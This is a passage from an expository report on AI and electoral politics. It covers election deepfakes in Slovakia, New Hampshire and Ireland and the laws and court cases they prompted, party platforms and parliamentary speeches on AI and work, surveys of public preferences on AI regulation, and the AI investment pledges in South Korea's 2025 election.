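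Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes. For the video to account for that lead, about 74,000 people would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of it, or about three for every four known views. A smaller effect could still have mattered, because one of the two parties Fico needed for a majority passed the 5% threshold by fewer than 20,000 votes. Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that the fake helped Fico by mobilizing disenchanted voters, but concedes that the analysis is speculative. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election and that over half believed false stories about election manipulation. The video may have confirmed a suspicion that many viewers already had.

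### A robocall in New Hampshire, 2024

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received an automated call imitating President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to "save your vote for the November election", as if they could vote only once that year. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a street magician made the voice with commercial software for $150. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the US telecommunications regulator, counts 9,581 calls, fewer than the roughly 25,000 Kramer had asked for.

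Biden was not on the ballot, so his supporters were asking people to write in his name. Kramer made the calls appear to come from the phone number of a leader of the write-in effort. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips' campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer told the jury that he had wanted to warn the public about AI.

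| Proceeding | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC penalty against Kramer | A 2009 law against false caller ID | $6 million, which Kramer refuses to pay |
| FCC case against Lingo Telecom, which carried calls | Caller ID rules | $1 million settlement |
| State criminal trial | Laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 counts, June 2025 |
| Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | The 1965 Voting Rights Act, a telephone law and state election laws | $22,500 and a ban on similar conduct, November 2025; Kramer refuses to pay |

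None of these laws was written for deepfakes. Eighteen days after the calls, the FCC also applied existing law, ruling that limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices covered AI-generated voices. Kramer's defense in the criminal trial was unrelated to AI. He argued that the national Democratic Party had not approved the primary's date, so the primary was a meaningless straw poll and the voter suppression law did not apply.

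The civil judgment is a weak precedent, though a League official called it a "critical precedent", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It rests on two assumptions that a defendant who appeared in court could contest. Kramer never appeared, so the court took the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

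All three voters who sued had recognized the call as fake and voted anyway. Kramer denied reducing turnout and pointed to Biden's wide victory (Fortune, 2024), but the margin does not show how many people stayed home. About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, and there were few enough calls that if one in ten had kept somebody home, turnout would have fallen by less than 1%.

### A false withdrawal in Ireland, 2025

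Days before Ireland's presidential election on October 24, 2025, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake news bulletin imitating those of RTÉ, the public broadcaster. An AI-generated newsreader introduced a deepfake of Catherine Connolly, the left-wing independent candidate, announcing that she was ending her campaign. The National's *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025) describes how a fake reporter then said that "Friday's election is now cancelled" and that Connolly's rival Heather Humphreys would become president automatically. A withdrawal was believable because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had quit the race earlier that month.

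Meta removed the video from Facebook after almost 12 hours and nearly 30,000 views. It acted after a newspaper contacted it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* attributes the removal to concerns raised by the Electoral Commission, and reports tens of thousands of views on X as well. RTÉ showed the fake with a label on its news, which warned many people who would otherwise never have heard of it.

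Connolly filed a complaint with the commission. Its head later told a parliamentary committee that dealing with such videos was like "whack-a-mole", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. In the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025), an intellectual property lawyer said that existing law gave people poor protection against misleading fakes. Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes, and turnout was slightly higher than in the previous presidential election, so any effect the fake had in keeping voters at home was too small to see.

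### Evidence on election results

The security center of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election and 11 in that summer's European Parliament and French elections combined. The center concluded that they had no meaningful effect on the results, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In an earlier study, it found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed.

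The center worded its conclusion more cautiously in January 2025. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a British parliamentary committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024. Stockwell reasoned that AI fakes were rare compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who engaged with them often already agreed with the message. Both reasons are plausible, but a count of viral posts does not measure how anyone voted, and polls are too imprecise to reveal a shift of a point or less, which can decide a close seat. Stockwell thought the danger was greater in local elections, where voters are more open-minded about the candidates and fewer people check facts.

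*AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) also found that AI disinformation in 2024 was less common and less effective than people had expected. A year later, the Turing center's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) described a worsening threat, including financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and fakes that are harder to debunk.

The 2026 US congressional elections were a larger test, because campaigns now published AI fakes under their own names. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of such ads. Many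 showed Democrats beside polarizing figures from their own party.

These advertisements did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a US Senate seat in Texas. But Republicans lost heavily across the country that year, and they might have lost by more without the advertisements. The election results are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

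A campaign can also lose support if voters know it uses AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about a planned campaign conversation, varying whether a human or a chatbot would conduct it and whether it would inform or persuade. In both countries people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and they trusted the organization behind it less, but they were not consistently less willing to take part. The researchers disclosed the chatbot in advance, whereas most of the 2026 advertisements did not mention AI, so their sponsors may have avoided this reaction.

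Fakes may do more damage by making people doubt what is real. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fabrication. Stockwell recounts that in Britain that summer, people abused a candidate online because an edited profile picture had convinced them that he did not exist. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts raised the same worry before the 2026 elections. Counting deepfakes misses this harm because the material people doubt is genuine.

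### What the laws prohibit

South Korea's parliament passed one of the strictest laws in December 2023. For the 90 days before a vote, it bans campaigning with AI-made audio, images or video that is hard to tell from reality. The ban applies even if the material is labelled or the person shown has consented, so candidates cannot use avatars of themselves, as Yoon Suk-yeol did in his winning 2022 presidential campaign. At other times, such material is legal if labelled. The election commission dealt with 388 illegal posts before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 before the 2025 presidential election. The ban did not stop people from making deepfakes, but it gave officials a quick way to have them taken down.

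Most US state laws are milder. They typically cover realistic fakes of candidates in the last two to four months before an election and permit them if they carry a disclaimer. Many exempt satire and news reporting, and many let the candidate shown in the fake ask a court to stop it. A few states, including Texas and Minnesota, prohibit some deepfakes outright.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies | Main penalty |
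|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Deepfake videos meant to harm a candidate or influence the result | Last 30 days | Up to a year in jail |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Deepfakes made without consent and meant to harm a candidate or influence the result | From 90 days before a party convention, or once absentee voting starts | Jail or a fine; a convicted candidate can lose office |
| South Korea, 2023 | Realistic AI campaign material, labeled or not | Last 90 days | Up to seven years in prison |
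| California, 2024 (struck down) | Deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's prospects | Last 120 days, and in some cases 60 days afterwards | Court orders and damages |

A law that applies only for a short period before an election interferes less with speech, but it doesn't cover deepfakes released earlier in the campaign. A deepfake from the race between Talarico and his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, was already in the news on September 9, 2026, almost four weeks before the Texas law would have applied. No federal rule filled the gap, as Dale Leal noted that October in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

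### California's laws in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber, posted a parody advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris' voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed one law against deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued the same day, and X later joined the litigation.

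The judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. The US Constitution protects many false statements, including lies about politics, unless they cause a recognized legal harm such as fraud or defamation. The government must show that a law restricting speech because of its content serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that California had reason to fear manipulated media, but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It covered content merely likely to damage a candidate's electoral prospects, which effective satire often does. Satirists could protect themselves with a label, but text of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls' video.

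Mendez thought the state could rely on rebuttals and existing remedies such as defamation suits. Supporters of deepfake laws answer that a rebuttal can come too late. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told the International Press Institute that the damage happens within hours while the response takes days. A defamation suit takes even longer. But a candidate who seeks an emergency court order must convince a judge, in a day or two, that a video is deceptive and not a joke.

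Mendez rejected the platform law on other grounds, ruling that California could not override a 1996 federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A third California law from the same month, which requires political committees to label their AI-made advertisements, was not part of the case. Judges have usually been more tolerant of disclosure rules for campaign advertising than of bans. They are also likely to accept narrow laws against lies about when or how to vote, which would cover a call like Kramer's but not a parody like Kohls'.

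### Why legislators acted so quickly

Politicians may have passed these laws to protect themselves, since they are the most likely victims of election deepfakes. Dade Phelan, a Republican and former speaker of the Texas House, proposed a disclosure rule in 2025 after a campaign mailing used a doctored photograph of him. Politicians in both parties face this risk, which would also explain why states as politically different as Alabama and New York passed similar laws.

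But members of Congress are just as exposed, and they passed no such law. A Senate committee approved several bills on AI in elections in May 2024, but none reached a floor vote. A year later, Congress almost unanimously passed the Take It Down Act against sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. The victims are mostly women and girls outside politics. Phelan's own bill passed the Texas House and died in the state Senate. Self-protection may explain why some legislators propose these laws, but it does not predict well which ones pass. This motive may weaken now that one party makes most of the fakes, since a ban would stop its own candidates from using them.

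A better explanation is that most state laws punish the person who publishes a deepfake and require little or nothing of the company whose software made it. Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already promised in February 2024 to combat deceptive election content, and they had little reason to fight laws that put the burden on somebody else. But when California imposed duties on platforms, X sued. Governor Newsom signed the deepfake laws on September 17, 2024, and twelve days later vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of frontier AI.

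The laws were also easy to write. States already required campaigns to say who had paid for an advertisement, so a label for AI content was a small addition, and legislators could copy one another's text. Extensive coverage of the Biden call gave them a reason to act in an election year. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that alarm about AI lets politicians present themselves as saviors while avoiding harder problems, such as distrust of institutions. A deepfake law suits this purpose because it costs almost nothing and few voters oppose it.

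### How much voters cared

Voters were worried. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in September 2024 that 57% of adults were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the presidential campaign. Republicans and Democrats answered almost identically, so neither party had much to gain by claiming the issue.

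There is no good evidence that voters ever ranked deepfakes among their most important issues. That same month, Pew asked which of ten issues would matter to people's presidential vote. The list included the economy, health care, immigration and abortion but nothing about AI. In other polls, people who worried about deepfakes may have chosen "democracy" as their issue. Candidates seem to have judged that the issue would win few votes. Several complained about fakes of themselves, but none ran a major national campaign on a promise to stop deepfakes, the way Hamon and Yang had campaigned for basic income.

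## 2023 to 2026: what parties said about AI in programs and parliaments

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. Many voters soon used AI themselves, and more politicians began to write it into election programs and raise it in parliament. Few people read election programs or records of parliamentary debates, so these are weak evidence of what won votes, but better evidence of how parties wanted to frame AI before voters pressed them on it.

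### The European Parliament election, June 2024

In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, by 523 votes to 46. Goldmann and Weissenbach (2025), in *New Issue, Old Topics?*, found that AI did not become a prominent issue in the campaign for the European elections three months later. The timing of the vote on the Act had given AI an unusually good chance of becoming a campaign issue.

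They analyzed the manifestos of the main European parties and of national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the European Parliament. They used a qualitative method, interpreting how each party described AI instead of relying on word counts. They could not have looked up the parties' positions in the best-known datasets on party politics, which do not account for AI, as Güttel points out in *Dimensions of Digital Futures*.

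Most parties presented AI as a technology that would transform the future. Parties on the left stressed regulation and social effects, while those on the right stressed economic opportunity. Both agreed that AI should be ethical, transparent and centered on people. Goldmann and Weissenbach conclude that AI reinforced existing party divisions.

The broad agreement may be why AI remained a minor issue. The large political groups had passed the AI Act together, so a voter who wanted AI regulated had little reason to prefer one over another.

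The European parties, which are alliances of national parties, differed mainly in the issues they linked to AI and digital technology. *EU Elections 2024* (2024), a comparison of seven manifestos by the Brussels think tank EPC, found that all of them recognized AI's importance. The center-right European People's Party wanted centers of excellence for AI and computing. The liberals wanted rules for digital technology in warfare, the Greens wanted to rid the internet of hate speech and discrimination, and the Socialists and the Left stressed good jobs. But none of the parties seemed to have explored how technological change would affect workers, the central issue of Benoît Hamon's 2017 campaign.

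In Germany, according to HIIG, the liberal Free Democrats wanted Europe to become a hotspot for "unbureaucratic AI". The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) had little to say about digital policy beyond opposing a digital euro. As in much of the rest of its program, it criticized the EU, calling it a "data kraken" that collects citizens' data and accusing it of using digital rules to monitor and censor them.

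### The Republican and Democratic platforms, 2024

The two American parties disagreed openly about AI regulation, unlike the main groups in Brussels, but neither emphasized the issue. The Republican National Committee adopted a 16-page platform on July 8, 2024, WTMJ (2024) reported. Two sentences of it dealt with AI, in the chapter on the economy under a heading about innovation, according to the Washington Examiner.

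The Republican Party promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. It also supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", as Fortune (2024) reported. Biden had signed the order in October 2023. According to Time, it was meant to address threats to civil rights, privacy and national security while promoting innovation. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

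The Democratic platform was much longer, at 92 pages, with seven paragraphs on AI. The party's platform committee approved the text on July 16, five days before Biden withdrew from the race, according to Ballotpedia's *The Democratic Party Platform, 2024*. Kamala Harris was the candidate when delegates adopted it on August 19, but the text still set out what would happen to AI policy in "President Biden's second term".

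The Democratic National Committee (2024) wrote that AI was helping to cure diseases and predict the weather, but that people were also using it to clone voices, commit fraud and undermine democracy. The party promised money for the AI Safety Institute, a government body that Biden had created to set standards for testing powerful models. Seven months after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, it also promised to ban voice impersonations and to give workers a say in how employers use AI.

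| | Republican platform | Democratic platform |
|---|---|---|
| Space for AI | Two sentences | Seven paragraphs |
| Diagnosis | Biden's order holds back innovation | AI brings both benefits and harms, including fraud, bias and cloned voices |
| Response | Repeal the order | Fund safety testing and research, ban voice impersonations, protect workers and consumers |
| What happened next | Trump repealed the order on his first day in office | The party lost the presidency and both houses of Congress |

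The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger safety rules, thought the Democrats had promised too little. Its *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) objects that, apart from the ban on voice impersonations, the proposals seemed to have no means of enforcement. The institute would write guidelines, and each company would decide whether to follow them. Labour, by contrast, promised British voters that summer that it would regulate developers of frontier AI through binding law.

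Many Republican voters did not share their party's dislike of AI regulation. *US Election* (Miller and Iyer, 2024) reports a YouGov poll of 1,161 voters from July 2024 in which 61% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI and 8% wanted less. Among Republicans, 52% wanted more. Trump could promise less regulation at little risk because AI was not yet a top concern for voters, as Fortune noted that month.

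Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order kept the platform's phrase "human flourishing" but replaced "free speech" with a demand for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", according to Fortune (2025). It also required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order.

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, but his victory is weak evidence that this message won votes. People who voted for him because of prices or immigration got his AI policy as well, whether or not they had heard of it. He could keep the promise without Congress, because a president can revoke an earlier president's executive order.

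### How two researchers searched 1.5 million speeches

Parties publish manifestos only every few years, but members of parliament speak much more often. Chueri and Törnberg collected speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, including those of the United States, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They used plenary debates from the lower house, or from the only house in parliaments with just one. After removing procedural remarks and remarks by the chair, they had 1,514,950 speeches.

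They searched the speeches in two steps. They first used word lists in many languages to find every speech that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies, which left 19,411. They deliberately made this search broad because later steps could not recover a missed speech. Many of the results had nothing to do with work, so an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each one and kept those that connected the technology to jobs, wages, skills, productivity or conditions at work. This left 5,317 speeches, about one in 285 of all those searched. In 3,076 of them the connection was direct.

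The model also recorded whether each speech presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and up to two responses the speaker proposed. It received each speech in the original language, without the speaker's party or the researchers' hypotheses. Withholding the party reduces the risk that the model assigned views to speakers based on their party, but does not remove it, since politicians often name their party in a speech.

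To check the model, a human coder classified 538 speeches. The coder agreed with 96.9% of the model's decisions that a speech was about AI and work, a measure called precision. The model found 95.7% of the speeches that the coder considered relevant, which is called recall. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.893 out of a possible 1 on diagnoses and 0.878 on responses. A second person then coded 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen because they were difficult, and the score for responses fell to 0.828.

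These scores pool all categories, so they mostly reflect how well the model recognized common responses and are a weaker check on rare ones such as compensation. But even if the model had missed half the proposals for compensation, their true share would have been under 5%.

### More attention, but little talk of compensation

The share of parliamentary speeches mentioning AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches on AI and work roughly tripled as a share of the total, from about one in 520 to one in 175. Taiwan and Singapore gave AI and work the most attention, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern of responses.

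More than half of the responses were enablement (second column). The last column is less reliable than the main figures because it comes from an exploratory analysis in which software grouped similar speeches and the researchers named the groups.

| Response | Share of all responses | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Growth and national investment, 39.1% |
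| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media, 36.1% |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees, 45.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support, 64.0% |

The figure for regulation overstates how much politicians wanted to restrain AI at work. The largest topic in that category was protecting artists, writers and the media, and another 23.7% concerned rules compatible with innovation. Limits on software that manages and monitors workers, and related safeguards, made up only 13.0%.

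Compensation came up about 125 times in more than three years. Chueri and Törnberg include basic income and shorter working hours in this category, but they count robot taxes as restriction. The 2.3% therefore covers proposals like Hamon's basic income but not his robot tax. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI has not yet produced a large, stable group of losers who could demand it. Speakers who did propose it mostly repeated existing ideas. In 2025, for example, a member of Canada's left-wing New Democratic Party argued that AI could replace workers and called for employment insurance and other income support.

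### Where party families differ

Parties in the 33 countries are hard to compare directly, because a German conservative speaks in a different national debate from an Argentine one. Chueri and Törnberg therefore grouped them into seven families and estimated how likely a speech from each family was to contain a given framing. Their model has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + δ<sub>year</sub> + γ<sub>family</sub> + u<sub>country</sub> + v<sub>party</sub>

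Here p is the probability that a speech contains the framing, α is a baseline, and the other terms adjust that baseline for the year, party family, country and individual party. The family term γ measures, for example, how far greens differ from conservatives after accounting for politicians being gloomier about AI in some countries than in others.

All the party families talked about AI and work at similar rates but described it differently. The table covers speeches with a clear diagnosis or response. A speech could describe both a threat and an opportunity.

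| Party family | Diagnosis | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine speeches in ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats | Opportunity in 80% to 86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |
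| Radical right | Close to the mainstream right, with slightly more threat | Enablement |

Social democrats have historically been the party of organized labor, but surprisingly, more of their speeches welcomed AI and called for investment than warned about it and called for regulation. Enabling AI is easier for the left to support than it sounds, because much of it consists of public investment and better public services. The strongest opposition to AI at work came from the radical left, which is small in most parliaments.

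Training was about equally common in almost every party family. A party can offer it to workers who fear losing their jobs and to employers who cannot find enough skilled staff, so it can support training without taking a position on AI.

Parties in government were also more likely than opposition parties of the same family, country and year to call AI an opportunity and favor enablement, while those in opposition leaned more toward threat and regulation. This gap was smaller than the one between the radical left and the other families. Governments are held responsible for economic growth and also buy AI, while opposition parties can warn about job losses without having to prevent them. Chueri and Törnberg do not show that taking office causes the difference, which would require following the same parties as they moved in and out of government.

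### Why the radical right welcomes AI

Radical right parties mostly praise AI in parliament. They would seem to have good reason to attack it as a threat to jobs, because earlier studies found that workers exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support them.

Chueri and Törnberg explain this by the themes such parties already use. A party that talks about national strength can easily argue that the country must not fall behind in AI or depend on foreigners for it. Workplace rules and stronger employee rights fit its message less well. Such a party can also keep blaming its voters' insecurity on immigration and elites. The AfD's attacks on Brussels in 2024 fit this account.

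The speeches cannot fully test the explanation, because the word lists miss any speech that blames immigrants for lost jobs without mentioning technology. The data show that radical-right parties do not blame AI, but not whom or what they blame instead.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks, because the earlier studies concerned robots, and Jacobs' survey found no significant link between fear of replacement by AI and support for right-wing or populist parties. Radical-right politicians may be quiet about AI and jobs because their voters are not asking them to discuss it. That could change if many of those voters visibly lost their jobs to AI, and Chueri and Törnberg expect that losses on that scale could give the radical right a new opportunity to mobilize.

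The data end in April 2026 and cover only AI and work, so they leave out debates about deepfakes, electricity bills and loss of control unless the speaker also mentioned jobs. A party that welcomes AI in the workplace may still oppose a data center or want limits on superintelligence. Speeches can also differ from votes, as when a member praises AI in a debate on growth and later votes for strict rules.

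### What kind of regulation citizens prefer

In December 2025 the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between different kinds of AI regulation. They surveyed at least 2,000 people in each country (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, let either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each participant judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

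Safety mattered most to people choosing between two proposals. A proposal aimed at safety won about 56% of the time, against 44% for one aimed at innovation. This 12-point gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the proposal aimed at safety about 60% of the time. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

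The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to be statistically significant. The preference was similar for all three uses of AI. For the workplace, though, people had no clear preference between rules written by governments and rules written by firms, which is a problem for a party that wants the state to control AI at work.

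People on the left and right, as measured by their views on inequality, public ownership and the role of government, wanted much the same kind of regulation. Their preference for safety depended more on whether they saw AI as risky and unpredictable than on their ideology. Since left-wing and right-wing parties describe AI so differently, they may be following their own traditions more than their voters' opinions.

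The contrast between citizens and parliament is clearest in Germany and the United States. Politicians there were among those who leaned most strongly toward presenting AI as an opportunity for work, while citizens were among those with the strongest preference for safety. One possible reason is that politicians resemble the better-off. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among people with high incomes, high education levels and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these.

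Lundgren and Tallberg describe a mismatch between what citizens want and what several governments do, and think policies favoring rapid innovation may meet public resistance. Chueri and Törnberg are more cautious, noting that studies of citizens and of parties cover different countries and periods and so cannot establish that parties fail to represent the public.

The two studies also measured different things. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people what AI regulation should aim for, while most of the parliamentary speeches proposed investment, and someone can want both public money for AI and strict safety rules. The people surveyed did not reject innovation either, since even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

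The experiment also forced people to choose between kinds of AI regulation, so it measured which kind they preferred, not how much they cared about the issue. Americans preferred safety by one of the widest margins of any country in the study, 13 months after electing a president who had promised to repeal Biden's safety rules.

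## 2025 and 2026: South Korea and Japan, where AI was a promise

Enablement, the most common response to AI in parliaments, became a leading campaign promise in South Korea in 2025. On April 14 Lee Jae-myung, the front-runner for president, visited the chip designer FuriosaAI and promised an era of 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) in AI investment. In Japan, a party that an AI engineer had founded in May 2025 won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Lee's victory and the Japanese party's seats are weak evidence that AI's promised benefits won votes, because Lee's rivals promised much the same as he did and the Japanese party also had an unusual position on tax.

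### Rival pledges in South Korea

South Korea held its presidential election early, on June 3, 2025, because the Constitutional Court had removed President Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative, for declaring martial law. Lee Jae-myung, who had led the opposition Democratic Party, made AI the first pledge of his campaign (Yoo, 2025, *Support for AI to rise significantly, South Korea's leading presidential candidate says*). He also promised to secure at least 50,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models (Daum, *AI takes center stage as candidates unveil plans*).

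His rivals soon made their own pledges. Kim Kyung-soo and Kim Dong-yeon, who were competing with him for the Democratic nomination, promised similar sums, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Candidates Pledge Hundreds of Trillions in Investment*. On April 30 the conservative Han Dong-hoon offered twice as much as Lee. The Asia Business Daily's *Han Donghoon Pledges 200 Trillion Won Investment Over 5 Years* describes a plan in which the government and private firms would each lead half of the investment, with 40 trillion won going to energy infrastructure. Kim Moon-soo, who beat Han for the conservative nomination, promised 100 trillion won, the same as Lee, according to the business news site Bizhankook.

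In earlier elections, candidates had treated AI as one of several industries to support. Candidates now presented AI as essential to the country's survival, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Pledges' Presented as a National Solution... Missing the 'How'*. Experts complained that none of the candidates had explained how their plans would work.

The candidates copied one another on AI, so the issue clearly had traction among politicians but gave voters little reason to prefer one candidate over another. Lee won with 49.4% of the vote, against 41.2% for Kim Moon-soo. Lee had lost to Yoon in 2022 with 47.8%, and anger over martial law could explain the entire gain of 1.6 percentage points.

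### From basic income to an "AI Basic Society"

In his 2022 campaign, Lee proposed a basic income that would rise to 1 million won a year for everyone, with another 1 million for people in their twenties. With a population of about 52 million, the universal part alone would have cost the state about 52 trillion won a year. His AI pledge came to about 20 trillion won a year if spread over five years, and private firms were to provide part of it, so he could make a bold promise without defending a large new tax.

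Lee still supported some redistribution. In March 2025 he suggested that if South Korea produced a company like the American chip designer Nvidia and the public owned 30% of it, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes. He wanted a national fund or the state to invest in AI and share the gains with citizens, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*.

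A shareholding would not have replaced a basic income by itself. Nvidia paid less than $1 billion in dividends in its 2025 financial year, so a 30% stake would have brought each South Korean less than $6. Most of the stake's value would have been in the share price, and the state could have raised that money only once, by selling the shares.

During the campaign, Lee called his goal an "AI Basic Society", adapting the name of his older welfare program. Bizhankook describes it as a digital welfare state in which everybody benefits from AI, not just a small group of capital holders. A project called "AI for All" would give the whole population access to generative AI services. This access may help people find work or do it better, but it does not replace the income of someone who has lost a job.

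Ahn Cheol-soo, a conservative politician who had founded a software company, mocked the plan as another "K-Nvidia". In The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Cheol-soo*, he accused Lee of knowing only how to shout "public, free, and unconditional investment". Ahn objected only to Lee's way of promoting the industry.

### What Lee did in office

When Lee took office on June 4, he promised a "pragmatic, market-oriented government", according to the Overseas Koreans Agency's *I will be president for everyone, encompassing and serving all people* (2025). Two weeks later the science ministry presented plans to spend about 16 trillion won on AI over five years, as The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide* reports. That was less than a sixth of the 100 trillion won, so other ministries, public funds and private firms would have to provide the rest.

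In November 2025 Lee presented what he called "the first national budget for the AI era", according to Bloomberg's *South Korea’s Lee puts AI center stage in first budget speech* (2025). It set aside about 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 amount. OpenAI's *South Korea Economic Blueprint* (2025) puts the government's pledge for AI over Lee's term at 150 trillion won of public and private money. But that is the size of the national growth fund, which also invests in chips, batteries and biotechnology, so the figure overstates the spending on AI alone.

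Lee's government is also paying for domestic AI models. *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*, a policy paper by Jang (장) on Lee's AI program, puts the budget at about 530 billion won until 2027. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. It dropped Naver Cloud in January 2026 because the company's model relied on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba and so was not independent enough.

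"AI for All" has been slower to take shape. In July 2025 Heo Eun-ah, a member of the committee planning Lee's program, said that work on the policy and its power supply was still in progress, according to Financial News' *'AI for Everyone', Detailed Plan Announced at National Report Meeting* (2025). That month, The Strategist's *Lee Jae-myung’s AI aspirations for South Korea may be too ambitious* (2025) warned that shortages of money and skilled people could keep the country from reaching Lee's goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers.

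### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's main AI law predates Lee's campaign. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on December 26, 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The near-unanimous vote helps explain why regulation didn't divide the candidates.

The Act supports the industry but also imposes a few duties. Companies must tell users when a service uses generative AI and label realistic artificial images, audio and video. Firms that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in hiring, lending or medical devices, must manage the risks and have people oversee it. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold that California also uses, must assess and reduce safety risks.

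Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the law bans no uses of AI. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. A large company may spend more on reporting and paperwork than it would on a fine.

### Team Mirai's program and software

Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an independent. He came fifth of 56 candidates with more than 150,000 votes, according to Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026). In May 2025 he founded Team Mirai ("mirai" means "future").

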